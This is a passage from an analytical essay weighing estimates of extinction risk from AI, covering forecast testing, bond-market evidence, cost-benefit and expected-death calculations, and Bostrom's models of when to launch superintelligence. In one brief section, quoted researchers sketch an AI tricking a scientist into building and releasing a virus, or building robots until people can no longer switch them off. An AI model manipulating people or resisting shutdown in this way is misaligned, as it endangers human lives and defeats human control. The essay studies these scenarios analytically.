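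She is right that survival won't settle the matter, just as it couldn't settle the dispute between the tournament's two groups. If humanity is still here in 2036, Hubinger can say that he gave survival almost a 90% chance. Low estimates have the same problem, because only extinction would refute LeCun, and nobody would survive to see it.

The two factors can be tested separately, though, and the first one fairly soon. Christiano's one in three for superintelligence within a year will meet its deadline in late 2027. Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* that in the most aggressive scenarios AI could be out of control by the end of that year. And anyone who arrives at 10% through a particular pair of numbers is committed to lowering the estimate if nothing happens. With a 50% chance of arrival, every year equally likely, five years without superintelligence leave a chance of

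$$\frac{0.25}{0.75} \approx 33\%$$

that it arrives in the remaining five. Multiplying by 20% gives 6.7% for the rest of the decade. A person who still said 10% in 2031 would owe an explanation of what had changed. Forecasters could make this easier by publishing their two factors and a few dates along with the total.

Khlaaf's objection is stronger against the second factor, at least as some people defend it. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks extinction is the most likely outcome and that the details of how it would happen don't matter, because a superintelligence would find methods beyond human imagination. Showing that a particular method would fail can't count against that view, but evidence about AI systems' motives could. If the systems became much more capable and still did what people intended even when they had the chance not to, Soares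 ought to become less worried.

### The missing physical steps

Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who also has a doctorate in microbiology, thinks appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence are "handwaving". He argues that making a virus requires getting the sequence, the temperature, the order of the steps and much else right, and that a single mistake makes the whole attempt fail. He also notes that anyone can find designs for chemical weapons online, but such weapons are rare because laws and supply controls stop people from making them. He accepts vague talk in a debate but wants a chain of physical evidence before governments legislate.

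In reply, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about future AI, says an AI wouldn't need hands. Scientists already ask AI systems which experiments to run, he says, so a much smarter one could trick somebody into building and releasing a virus. Soares imagines an AI running an automated laboratory, or robots that build factories and more robots until people can no longer switch them off.

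It is sometimes possible to predict an outcome without knowing the steps. A chess beginner, for example, can be sure of losing to a grandmaster. But that confidence comes from a long record of beginners losing to grandmasters under fixed rules, and no such record exists for superintelligence. The comparison also supports only the claim that people would lose control. Killing everyone would be a further step, which the RAND team found very hard to complete by any of the routes they studied.

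Xing's objection is strongest against the ten-year deadline. Soares's robots need mines, factories and power stations, and Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his own dates for bringing a humanoid robot to market. A superintelligence might build much faster than people do, but nobody has shown how much faster. Xing's argument justifies a good deal of caution about large values for the second factor, but not a value of zero, since human experts have no experience of what a far better scientist could do with a biology laboratory.

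### Pensions and interest rates

We might expect people who believed they had a 10% chance of dying with everyone else by 2036 to behave differently, but Hubinger still works at Anthropic. Nanda says he would leave DeepMind if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risks, but most people who accept such figures presumably still pay into a pension.

People who believe the claim and still save for a pension aren't being inconsistent, because a 10% risk leaves a 90% chance of needing the pension. People in their early sixties already face a yearly risk of death of about 1%, and few of them spend all their savings. Believing the claim should lead a person to save a little less and perhaps change careers or vote differently, but other people could easily miss these changes.

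Financial markets might reveal small changes in belief, because millions of people trade in them. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish developed this idea in 2023, in work they titled *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. A real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. In the standard model it is roughly

$$r = \rho + h + \gamma g$$

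Here $\rho$ is impatience, $h$ is the annual hazard, $g$ is the growth of consumption, and $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they grow richer. Money repaid after extinction is worthless, so lenders who expect extinction ask for more interest. Lenders who expect AI to make everyone rich also ask for more, because they expect to have little need for the money by then. Long-term real rates should therefore be high if people expect either outcome. Chow and colleagues supported the model with data showing that real rates tend to be higher where forecasters expect faster growth. They concluded from the low long-term rates of the time that markets expected neither outcome within about thirty years.

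If the 10% risk Hubinger estimates affects only lenders' chance of being alive to collect, a ten-year bond loses 10% of its value to them, and they will want about 1.1 percentage points more interest a year. That is small compared with ordinary movements in yields. The real yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from about −1% in 2021 to about 2% in 2023, which most economists attribute to inflation and central banks' response to it.

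However, the prediction depends heavily on the two numbers behind the 10%. In the extreme case where superintelligence makes all survivors so rich that repayment is worth nothing to them, the bond has value only if superintelligence doesn't arrive.

| Arrival by 2036 | Extinction given arrival | Extra real interest per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 1.1 points |
| 50% | 20% | 7.2 points |
| 80% | 12.5% | 17.5 points |

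Increases of 7 or 17 points would be impossible to miss, so the argument is mainly evidence about the first factor. It suggests that investors as a group don't expect superintelligence soon, but provides little evidence about how dangerous superintelligence would be.

The argument has weaknesses even for the first factor. Many savers may expect AI to take their jobs and leave the gains to a few companies. They would then save more, which would push interest rates down. Traders who are convinced of the danger also have little to gain by correcting the market, because a bet against long-term bonds pays only if other investors come to agree while people are still alive and still want money. Chow and colleagues can answer that such traders should at least borrow and spend now, but borrowing by a few thousand people in California is too small to move the world's bond markets.

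Markets can also be wrong about events without a precedent. Until the last week of July 1914, with a world war days away, investors in London priced bonds as if peace would hold, as the historian Niall Ferguson has documented. They did so despite having money at stake and newspapers full of warnings.

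## Using the estimates to rank AI against other problems

A government has to decide how much to spend on AI risk and on pandemics, roads or schools. People choosing a career or a charity make the same choice on a smaller scale. Some of them put AI first because of extinction estimates, while others think the estimates are too poor to use.

### What a government should pay for a lower risk

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley assess a ten-year package of US government measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They use cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already apply to road-safety and pollution rules. The package includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network to search wastewater for new germs, steps to take nuclear missiles off high alert, and research on AI safety. They count an event as a global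 catastrophe only if it kills at least 5 billion people.

The method needs a price for safety, which economists call the value of a statistical life. They estimate it from what people pay for smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, or from the extra wages people demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one death on average. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, but Shulman and Thornley use the low end of its range, about $7 million.

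| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Assumed cut in the chance of a global catastrophe this decade | 0.1 percentage points |
| Cut in each American's chance of dying in one (at least 5 in 9 people die) | 0.055 points |
| American deaths avoided on average, out of 330 million people | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million each | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after discounting at 7% a year for ten years | $646 billion |
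| Cost of the package | under $400 billion |

Shulman and Thornley deliberately discount the benefits heavily. They use the higher of the two discount rates in US guidance and assume that the government pays the full cost at the start of the decade but gets the benefits only at the end. The benefits still exceed the cost by more than 50%.

This result doesn't depend on future generations. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who were alive in 2025, and those years alone are worth about $517 billion. The calculation also leaves out everyone in other countries. Longtermists, who give great weight to the far future, often argue that extinction would be terrible because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny cuts in risk, which voters would never accept. Under cost-benefit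 analysis, people would pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them.

The weakest number is the first one in the table. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit everything we know about ours, and claim the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. Nobody could check that judgement by observation. If the true cut in risk were below about 0.06 percentage points, the package would fail the test in the table. With the $11.8 million figure and a 3% discount rate, a cut of just 0.025 points would be enough to pass. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is the better estimate.

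The total risk limits how much the package can cut. Using Ord's figures, Shulman and Thornley put the risk of a global catastrophe from the three sources at 17% over a century, or 1.85% over a decade, so the package would have to remove about a twentieth of the decade's risk. But Ord's figure for AI includes futures in which people lose control without dying, and the 17% assumes that a full-scale nuclear war would kill 5 billion people. If the real risk for the decade were 0.2%, the package would have to remove half of it.

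AI research accounts for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, so the package could pass a cost-benefit test even if that research achieved nothing. We can test the research separately using the same valuation, in which cutting the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion. The research would then be worth $10 billion if it lowered that risk by about 1 in 65,000. If AI poses a 1% risk over the decade, the research has to remove only 0.15% of that risk. If AI poses a 0.01% risk, the research has to remove about 15% of it, and if the risk is 0.001%, even removing all of it would not be worth $10 billion.

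Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*, using a model of economic growth in which a benevolent planner weighs the wealth AI could bring against the chance that it ends humanity. In their preferred version, each addition to wealth benefits people less than the last, and the total benefit has a ceiling. A future of unlimited riches is then only somewhat better than an ordinary one, so the planner would pay a great deal to avoid even a small risk of extinction. Without the ceiling, the planner would still pay a lot, but the promised wealth could justify taking the gamble. However, we can't infer from the planner's willingness to pay for safety whether safety research can provide it.

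### Expected deaths at 10%, 1% and 0.01%

A simpler way to compare problems is to multiply the probability of a disaster by the number of people it would kill. With 8.3 billion people alive, a 10% risk of extinction amounts to 830 million expected deaths. This is an average over possible futures, since extinction would either kill everyone or not happen.

Suppose a programme costs $25 billion (an invented figure) and removes one hundredth of the risk, for example by cutting it from 10% to 9.9%.

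| Risk at the start | Expected deaths | Deaths avoided on average | Cost per death avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 830 million | 8.3 million | $3,000 |
| 1% | 83 million | 830,000 | $30,000 |
| 0.01% | 830,000 | 8,300 | $3 million |

According to 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, the best global health charities can save a child's life for about $3,000, while health services in rich countries will spend over $1 million to save a life. If the risk of extinction is 10%, the programme saves lives at about the same cost as the best charities. At 1%, it costs ten times as much per life, which is still far less than health services in rich countries will spend. At 0.01%, a donor would save far more lives per dollar by funding malaria nets.

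If the US government counted only American deaths, each death avoided would cost 25 times the amount in the table, because Americans are about one in 25 of the world's people. The cost would be $750,000 at a 1% risk, which easily passes the Department of Transportation's test, and $75 million at a 0.01% risk, which fails it.

A 1% cut in risk can mean a cut of one percentage point or of one hundredth of the existing risk. 80,000 Hours writes that lowering a risk of killing everyone "by 1%" is equivalent to saving about 80 million lives, which is true of a cut of one percentage point, such as from 10% to 9%. Removing one hundredth of a 10% risk lowers it to 9.9% and saves a tenth as many. A cut of 0.1 points saves 8.3 million lives whether the risk starts at 10% or at 1%, but a risk of 0.01% is too small to cut by that much.

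People who care mainly about deaths should also be wary of ranking problems by their chance of causing extinction. A war that killed 99% of humanity would be almost as deadly as one that killed everyone, but it wouldn't count as extinction if the survivors recovered. Ord's estimates put the existential risk from AI at a hundred times that from nuclear war. But Shulman and Thornley report that he also gave full-scale nuclear war a 5% chance over the century. If such a war killed 5 billion people, it would account for 250 million expected deaths. AI would account for 830 million if every catastrophe covered by Ord's 10% estimate for AI killed everyone, and about 280 million if only a third of them did. Expected deaths from AI would then be about three times those from nuclear war in the first case, and only slightly higher in the second.

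### How much an extra person can do

A high probability of disaster makes a problem important, but not necessarily a good use of the next person's time. That also depends on whether effort lowers the risk and on how many people are already working on it, since the first researchers usually take the most promising projects. The sun, for example, will certainly make the Earth uninhabitable one day, but nobody should work on that now, because nothing we do today would help.

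Suppose 100,000 people work on a danger with a 10% chance of ending humanity and 1,000 people work on another with a 1% chance. Suppose also that doubling the workforce on either danger would remove a tenth of its risk. Each new person would then reduce the chance of extinction ten times as much by working on the smaller risk as by working on the larger one.

80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers, ranks problems by multiplying scale, solvability and neglectedness. One way to write this is

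$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{share solved}} \times \frac{\text{share solved}}{\text{\% more effort}} \times \frac{\text{\% more effort}}{\text{extra person}}$$

Scale is the good done by solving a given share of the problem. Solvability is the share that a 1% increase in effort would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage by which one more person would increase that effort. Because the three factors are multiplied together, a low score on one can move a problem far down the ranking.

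The case for prioritizing AI depends largely on how neglected it is. 80,000 Hours puts annual spending at about $1 billion for keeping advanced AI under control, $10 billion for preventing catastrophic pandemics and $100 billion for climate change. These figures depend heavily on what is counted, and the same article gives $1.6 trillion for all climate finance worldwide. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* cites a 2025 analysis that found 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI, but estimates the true number at a few thousand. Either number is smaller than the World Health Organization's staff of more than 8,000.

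80,000 Hours ranks loss of control of advanced AI, AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics as the three most pressing problems, and considers them nearly tied. The second could leave everyone alive under a dictator, so its high rank doesn't depend on a chance of extinction. The near tie between AI and pandemics is more surprising, because Ord gives AI three times the risk and it receives a tenth of the money that pandemics do, which together would put it ahead by a factor of thirty. For the two to tie, extra effort on pandemics would have to be about thirty times as effective. That is possible, since we already know how to stockpile masks and test waste water, whereas AI researchers disagree radically about what would help and find it hard to tell whether they are making progress. But nobody has measured how solvable either problem is, and an error in judging this could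 reverse the order.

A much weaker claim has wider support. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI scientists, including Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed it, as did the heads of three leading AI companies. The statement gave no probability, date or policy, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 50% could both honestly sign it. It also didn't rank AI above pandemics or nuclear war, although both groups in the 2022 tournament had ranked it above them as an extinction risk. The signatures are evidence that many experts take extinction from AI seriously, but a government can't use them to decide how to divide its money.

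### Urgency for people alive now

If there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a few decades, AI is an urgent problem even for people who don't care about unborn generations. Most of the victims would be people alive today, and we already spend heavily to protect people from much smaller dangers.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly any mental task as well as people. *AGI x-risk timelines*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends preparing for the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, rather than the later date by which it has a 50% chance, because being unprepared could be fatal. Borrowing a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the post says that humanity would be doing a lot more about a 10% chance of aliens landing in the next 10 to 15 years than it is doing about AI.

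The 10% in that post is the chance that AGI arrives, not the chance that it kills anyone. The post cites a survey of people working on AI risk whose median estimate of existential risk was 30%. Multiplying the two gives 3%, and part of that covers outcomes people would survive. A commenter objected that the post's main source had given a little over 10% for 14 years, and the poster agreed that this was more like 6% or 7% for ten, which lowers the product to about 2%. Forecasts of AGI's arrival have moved much earlier since then, so the same argument could now start from a higher number. Even 2% would mean 166 million expected deaths if every such outcome killed everyone, which is surely enough to make the problem urgent.

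The argument is weaker over longer time horizons. If the entire 10% risk falls in the next ten years, nearly all the victims would be people alive today. If the risk is spread evenly over a century, someone with 45 years left to live has a 4.6% chance of dying this way. If it all falls in the 2090s, most adults alive now will have died of other causes by then.

People who aren't born yet can still be victims. 80,000 Hours gives the example of someone who leaves broken glass in a forest, where a child cuts a foot on it a hundred years later. But later and perhaps better-informed people will have time to deal with a distant danger, and standard cost-benefit analysis heavily discounts the benefit of preventing it. A benefit seventy years away counts for about an eighth of its value at a 3% discount rate and for less than a hundredth at 7%. The ordinary case for acting immediately is therefore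 much stronger for someone who accepts Hubinger's ten years than for someone who accepts 10% by 2126.

### Thorstad's objection that high risk lowers the value of survival

Many longtermists go further and claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more valuable than fighting poverty or disease, because of all the people who could live in the future. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) argues that a high risk usually weakens this case, though it seems natural to expect the opposite.

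He starts with a simple model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Each century of human life has the same value $v$, and in each century humanity has the same probability $r$ of going extinct. The chance of surviving $i$ centuries is $(1-r)^i$, so the expected value of the future is

$$v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = \frac{v(1-r)}{r}$$

The future is worth nearly a thousand centuries if $r$ is 0.1%, but only four if $r$ is 20%, because humanity would then probably die out soon anyway.

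Now suppose that we cut this century's risk by a fraction $f$, so that it falls from $r$ to $(1-f)r$, and later centuries stay as dangerous as before. The chance of getting through this century rises by $fr$. Getting through it is worth $v$ for this century plus $v(1-r)/r$ for everything after it, which adds up to $v/r$. The gain is therefore

$$fr \times \frac{v}{r} = fv$$

and $r$ has dropped out. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether it starts at 20% or at 2%. Removing it completely is worth one century and no more.

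If we instead reduce the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, the reduction is worth less when the risk is higher, because a high risk in every century leaves less expected future to save. A cut of one point is worth $0.01v/r$, which is half the value of a century when $r$ is 2% but only a twentieth when $r$ is 20%.

Safety work still has value under Thorstad's result. A century of life for 8.3 billion people is 830 billion years, so removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth 83 billion years of life. But his model rules out the idea that any tiny cut in risk beats everything else. Removing one trillionth of the risk is worth about ten months of one person's life, and there are many better ways to help people. Shulman and Thornley's case is unaffected, because they count only near-term benefits.

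The result holds under some changes to the model. If the value of each century grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first, removing a tenth of a 20% risk is still worth only half as much as the present century. If we could instead remove a tenth of the risk from every future century, the gain would still be only five-ninths of a century's value.

The best reply is that the risk won't stay high. Carl Sagan described a "time of perils" after a species acquires the power to destroy itself and before it learns to manage that power. If humanity gets through this period and the risk then becomes very low, survival now leads to an enormous future. Thorstad calculated the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk in that case, assuming a 20% risk in each century of the perilous period.

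| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

In the simple model, the same cut is worth 0.1v. The future becomes hugely valuable only if the dangerous period is short and the risk after it is very low.

Thorstad doubts that both will be true. Some people hope that humanity will grow wiser, but they say little about how this would reduce the risk by a large factor. Others expect settling space to protect us, but a colony on Mars would mainly protect against natural disasters, which are a tiny part of Ord's total. Thorstad thinks the best argument is Leopold Aschenbrenner's, that people spend more on safety as they become richer because further consumption matters less to them. In Aschenbrenner's model, though, consumption creates the danger.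 Most pessimists worry about new technology, which can keep becoming more dangerous even if consumption stops growing. Every country would also prefer to let others pay for safety.

AI might end the dangerous period, for example if a well-designed system helped humanity manage every other threat. Thorstad leaves this possibility aside, although it is probably the main reason why people who worry about AI expect the risk to fall. But if only the danger from AI ends once humanity has survived its arrival, and other dangers continue, the expected future is still not enormous. Suppose AI poses a 10% risk this century only, and everything else poses 7.4% in every century. Removing a tenth of the AI risk is then worth about 0.125v, a little over twice the 0.056v it would be worth if the danger from AI came back every century.

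A reader who is unsure about the later risk should average over the possibilities, and the average depends mostly on the most hopeful ones. Even a one in ten chance of the 160v case adds 16v to the average. So a defender of astronomical value needs to show only a fair chance that the risk will fall very far. But then the ranking of AI against poverty depends on a guess about the safety of centuries that nobody can study, which is much harder to defend than an estimate for the next thirty years.

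### Probabilities that governments shouldn't trust

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't base decisions on estimates of existential risk from AI. They accept that waiting for concrete evidence might mean acting too late, but they reply that governments have to prioritise, and give alien invasion as an example of a risk that governments don't spend much time on.

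They argue that the risk of extinction from AI can't be estimated from past cases, as car insurers estimate accidents, or from well-tested theory, as astronomers estimate asteroid impacts. That leaves personal judgement, which a sceptic has no reason to accept. They describe the resulting estimates as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification", because attaching a percentage to a vague worry makes it look like a measurement. They add that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine.

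Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, replies that probabilities for such events are useful and can help policymakers. Hickman was a product manager at Metaculus, which has an obvious interest in the answer, but there is a good argument for this view. A government can't avoid the question by refusing to name a number. If it decides that $10 billion of AI safety research isn't worth the money, it is acting as if the research would cut the risk by less than about 1 in 65,000, on Shulman and Thornley's terms, either because the risk is small or because the research would do little to reduce it.

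Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that governments should look for policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates and would help even if the risk from AI were negligible. Shulman and Thornley's package includes such policies. They calculate that its pandemic measures are worth their cost just for preventing outbreaks as bad as COVID-19, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, even if the measures do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction.

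A long halt to AI development, by contrast, makes sense only if the danger is large, because it would deprive people of medicines and other benefits. Anyone who supports or rejects a halt has to judge whether the risk is high enough to justify it, though they needn't know whether it is 5% or 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect some restrictions on AI to increase existential risk, which is also a forecast about an unprecedented situation.

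Their criticism applies most strongly to using a particular percentage to give AI an exact place on a list of problems. It applies less strongly to asking which decisions would stay the same across the whole range of serious estimates. A modest research programme is worth funding across that range, unless the risk is extremely low or the research is useless. Whether AI deserves more money than every other problem depends on which estimate is used.

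### Whether extinction warnings draw attention from present harms

Some critics object to ranking extinction highly when AI already harms people through biased decisions, false information and loss of privacy. They say talk of extinction distracts the public and governments from these harms and suits AI companies. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues reconstruct this argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), drawing on a *Nature* editorial and statements by researchers such as Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell. Thorstad has also made a version of it.

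Swoboda and colleagues break the argument into the claims that warnings about extinction attract investment to AI, let technology executives dominate the debate, and turn politicians towards future dangers. They find little evidence for any of these effects. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment, and executives in other industries have usually tried to play down the risks of their products. California's governor signed several bills on fake images and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The group does accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased material from training data may do nothing to keep a superintelligence under control. The group isn't entirely neutral, because one member, Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

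An experiment can compare attention to present harms with and without warnings of extinction, which the examples from California can't do. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed people different news headlines about AI, some warning of catastrophe and others describing current harms or benefits. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* quotes Hoes as saying there were 10,800 participants. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Participants were also consistently more concerned about current harms than about extinction. The University of Zurich, where both researchers work, described the study as the first to provide systematic data on the question.

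This is good evidence about what ordinary readers feel just after seeing a headline, but weaker evidence about money and time, which people can't expand as easily as their worries. A foundation that hires a researcher to study superintelligence can't also pay that person to investigate biased hiring software, and a parliamentary committee has limited time. Some work helps with both problems, such as letting outside inspectors test AI systems before release. Where the two compete, ranking extinction higher will leave less for present harms, even if the public remains concerned about them.

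## Whether risk from other problems is a reason to hurry AI

Ranking AI against pandemics or nuclear war treats them as competing for the same money. But some people hope AI will solve the other problems, and conclude that the danger from those problems is a reason to build it sooner.

The case for hurrying AI starts from the dangers the world already faces. Nobody has a reliable plan for keeping nuclear weapons unused for centuries, and the knowledge needed to make a dangerous germ keeps spreading. A superintelligence that did what people wanted could help governments avoid wars, design defences against new bioweapons and warn of dangers that nobody has thought of. If it would remove most of these risks, each year of delay leaves people exposed to them, so the danger of building AI should be compared with the danger of waiting.

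This does show that delay has a downside. But the downside could be much smaller than the benefit of waiting, so the argument is incomplete without estimates of both.

### Risks that accumulate and risks run once

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks, which accumulate for as long as a situation lasts, from step risks, which people run once, in moving from one situation to another. Ord calls the second kind transition risks.

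A family living below a cracked dam faces a state risk, because each extra night is another chance for the dam to burst. If the only road out crosses an icy mountain pass, the drive is a transition risk, because the family will make it only once. The drive will be safer after the thaw, but the dam may burst before then.

In the argument for hurrying, nuclear weapons and engineered germs are state risks, which add up for as long as we're exposed to them, and building superintelligence is a one-time risk. This isn't entirely right, because people could go on misusing powerful AI long after it arrived. That part of the danger from AI is also a state risk, and building AI earlier adds years of exposure to it.

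### When waiting pays

Let $a_0$ be the chance that AI causes extinction if people build it now, and $a_T$ the chance if they wait $T$ years. Let $h$ be the annual hazard from everything else. If people build AI now, humanity survives with probability $1-a_0$. If they wait, humanity has to survive $T$ years of other dangers and then survive AI. Waiting gives the better odds if

$$(1-h)^T(1-a_T) > 1-a_0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a_T < 1-\frac{1-a_0}{(1-h)^T}$$

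Suppose AI carries a 10% risk now and a ten-year wait is possible. The table shows how far the wait would have to lower the AI risk under different assumptions about other problems.

| Assumed risk from other problems | Risk during the ten-year wait | AI risk must fall from 10% to below |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' 1% by 2100, less their 0.38% for AI | 0.08% | 9.9% |
| Ord's remainder without AI, 7.4% a century | 0.8% | 9.3% |
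| 0.1% a year | 1% | 9.1% |
| 10% over 30 years (0.35% a year) | 3.5% | 6.8% |

If the extinction risk from causes other than AI is 0.1% a year, ten years of work must remove just under a tenth of the danger from AI for waiting to lower the overall risk. At 0.35% a year, the work must remove about a third. None of the estimates of non-AI risk examined so far reaches 0.35% a year. Even Ord's, with AI excluded, comes to about 2.3% over thirty years, or roughly 0.08% a year.

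The formula counts only survival, so it leaves out AI's other possible benefits and harms. It also assumes that safe AI removes all the other risks at once. If AI removed only half of them, building it early would prevent less harm, and in the 0.1% case the threshold would rise from 9.1% to about 9.5%.

A similar calculation gives the best length for a wait. Waiting one more year lowers the chance of survival by about $h(1-a)$ because of other risks, and raises it by however much the AI risk falls that year, so waiting makes sense until the two are equal. Binder (2021) used a rule of this kind in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised by how easily accepting an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

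Whether to hurry AI depends heavily on how fast safety improves. Suppose AI poses a 10% risk of extinction and other problems pose a 0.1% risk each year. If safety research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year, delaying AI by about 22 years minimizes the total risk of extinction, lowering it from 10% to about 3%. If the research removes only a hundredth of the remaining AI risk each year, the best delay is about ten years, but it is hardly worthwhile because it lowers the total only from 10% to 9.95%.

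### Which risks belong in the calculation

The $h$ in the formula must exclude AI. Using Ord's full estimate of one in six per century would count the danger from AI twice and give a threshold of 8.3% instead of 9.3%. The mistake is much worse with Hubinger's figure of more than 10% in a decade, which is a risk from AI itself. Treating it as the risk from other problems over the ten-year wait would imply that waiting couldn't improve the odds even if it made AI perfectly safe. Hubinger's estimate therefore doesn't support the argument for hurrying, although such a high figure can sound like a reason to hurry.

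AI may also raise the other risks before it lowers them. Systems that fall short of superintelligence could help people make new bioweapons, run swarms of armed drones or push rival governments towards war. A pause would therefore be more dangerous if it began after such systems had spread than if it began before. If these systems tripled the extinction risk from other causes from 0.1% to 0.3% a year, a ten-year pause would reduce the total risk only if it cut the AI risk from 10% to below 7.3%.

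The effect of a successful launch on other risks is also uncertain. A single superintelligence that policed the world might end war and bioterrorism, though humans would lose some control of the future. If thousands of companies and governments instead had their own powerful systems, the other risks might stay high or rise, in which case the argument for hurrying would fail even if AI itself never harmed anyone.

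Superintelligence is also not the only possible source of help. Weaker AI can already speed up some research, and a reader commenting on Bostrom's latest paper called it a false dichotomy that humanity must either build superintelligence or stop getting wiser and better coordinated. If tools short of superintelligence made the years of waiting safer, $h$ would fall and waiting would be less dangerous.

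### Bostrom's calculation for people alive now

The argument for speed is much stronger if we count the deaths of individuals and ignore the survival of the species. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes a person-affecting view, on which only the interests of existing people matter. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and ageing, and nearly everyone now alive will die within decades. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

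His simplest model gives the average person 40 more years of life without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at that death rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. Building it at once then raises life expectancy as long as the chance $x$ of disaster satisfies

$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40$$

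which holds for any $x$ below about 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Waiting might make AI safer, so Bostrom doesn't conclude that anyone should accept a 97% risk. He next models the best time to launch, and the table gives some of the results.

| Share of remaining AI risk removed each year | 5% risk at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
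| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A long delay in launching AI makes sense only if the risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace, because fast progress would soon finish the safety work and waiting achieves little when progress is very slow. In Bostrom's calculation, a 10% risk that falls by a tenth each year would mean launching immediately, whereas the species-survival calculation gave a 22-year wait for the same AI risk. The results differ because Bostrom in effect replaces the 0.1% annual hazard to humanity with each person's 2.5% annual chance of dying.

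Bostrom then allows for the possibility that people care less about distant years, enjoy life more after superintelligence, and value their thousandth extra year less than their first. With moderate settings for all three, and a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait before launch grows from 8 months to 13, and his planner would still launch with a 17.9% chance of killing everyone.

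Bostrom also separates the time before people can build superintelligence from the time between building it and releasing it. He assumes that safety work goes fastest just after the system exists, because researchers can then test the system itself. He therefore advises building it quickly and releasing it slowly. For a 20% risk, the best pause between building and release ranges from none to about 16 months across his eight scenarios.

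The 2.5% annual death rate gives the right average lifespan but puts too many of the deaths in the near future. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 0.75% of humanity a year. That is less than a third of the model's rate, because most people are young and will die much later. With a realistic rate for the next decade (0.75% rising to about 0.9%), Bostrom's simple timing formula gives a best wait of roughly ten years instead of eight months for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth a year. For a 10% risk, the best wait is about four years instead of none. So even someone who cares only about people alive today has more reason to wait than his tables imply.

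The average also hides a conflict between people's interests. An 85-year-old may not live to see a launch ten years from now, while a healthy 20-year-old almost certainly will. Bostrom says that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, and that giving extra weight to the worst off would shorten the best wait.

### Objections to leaving out future people

Most of the objections concern whose interests Bostrom counts. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objects that ordinary people want things that a sum of healthy life-years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. He expects others to quote the paper as general support for hurrying AI, despite its caveats. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, adds that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation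 should have gambled humanity's future on a slim chance of immortality.

Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may be part of a more plausible view and is worth working out separately. He also noted that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant future generations. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none. This seems right, since a parent who spends little on hypothetical great-grandchildren could still be horrified to learn there would never be any.

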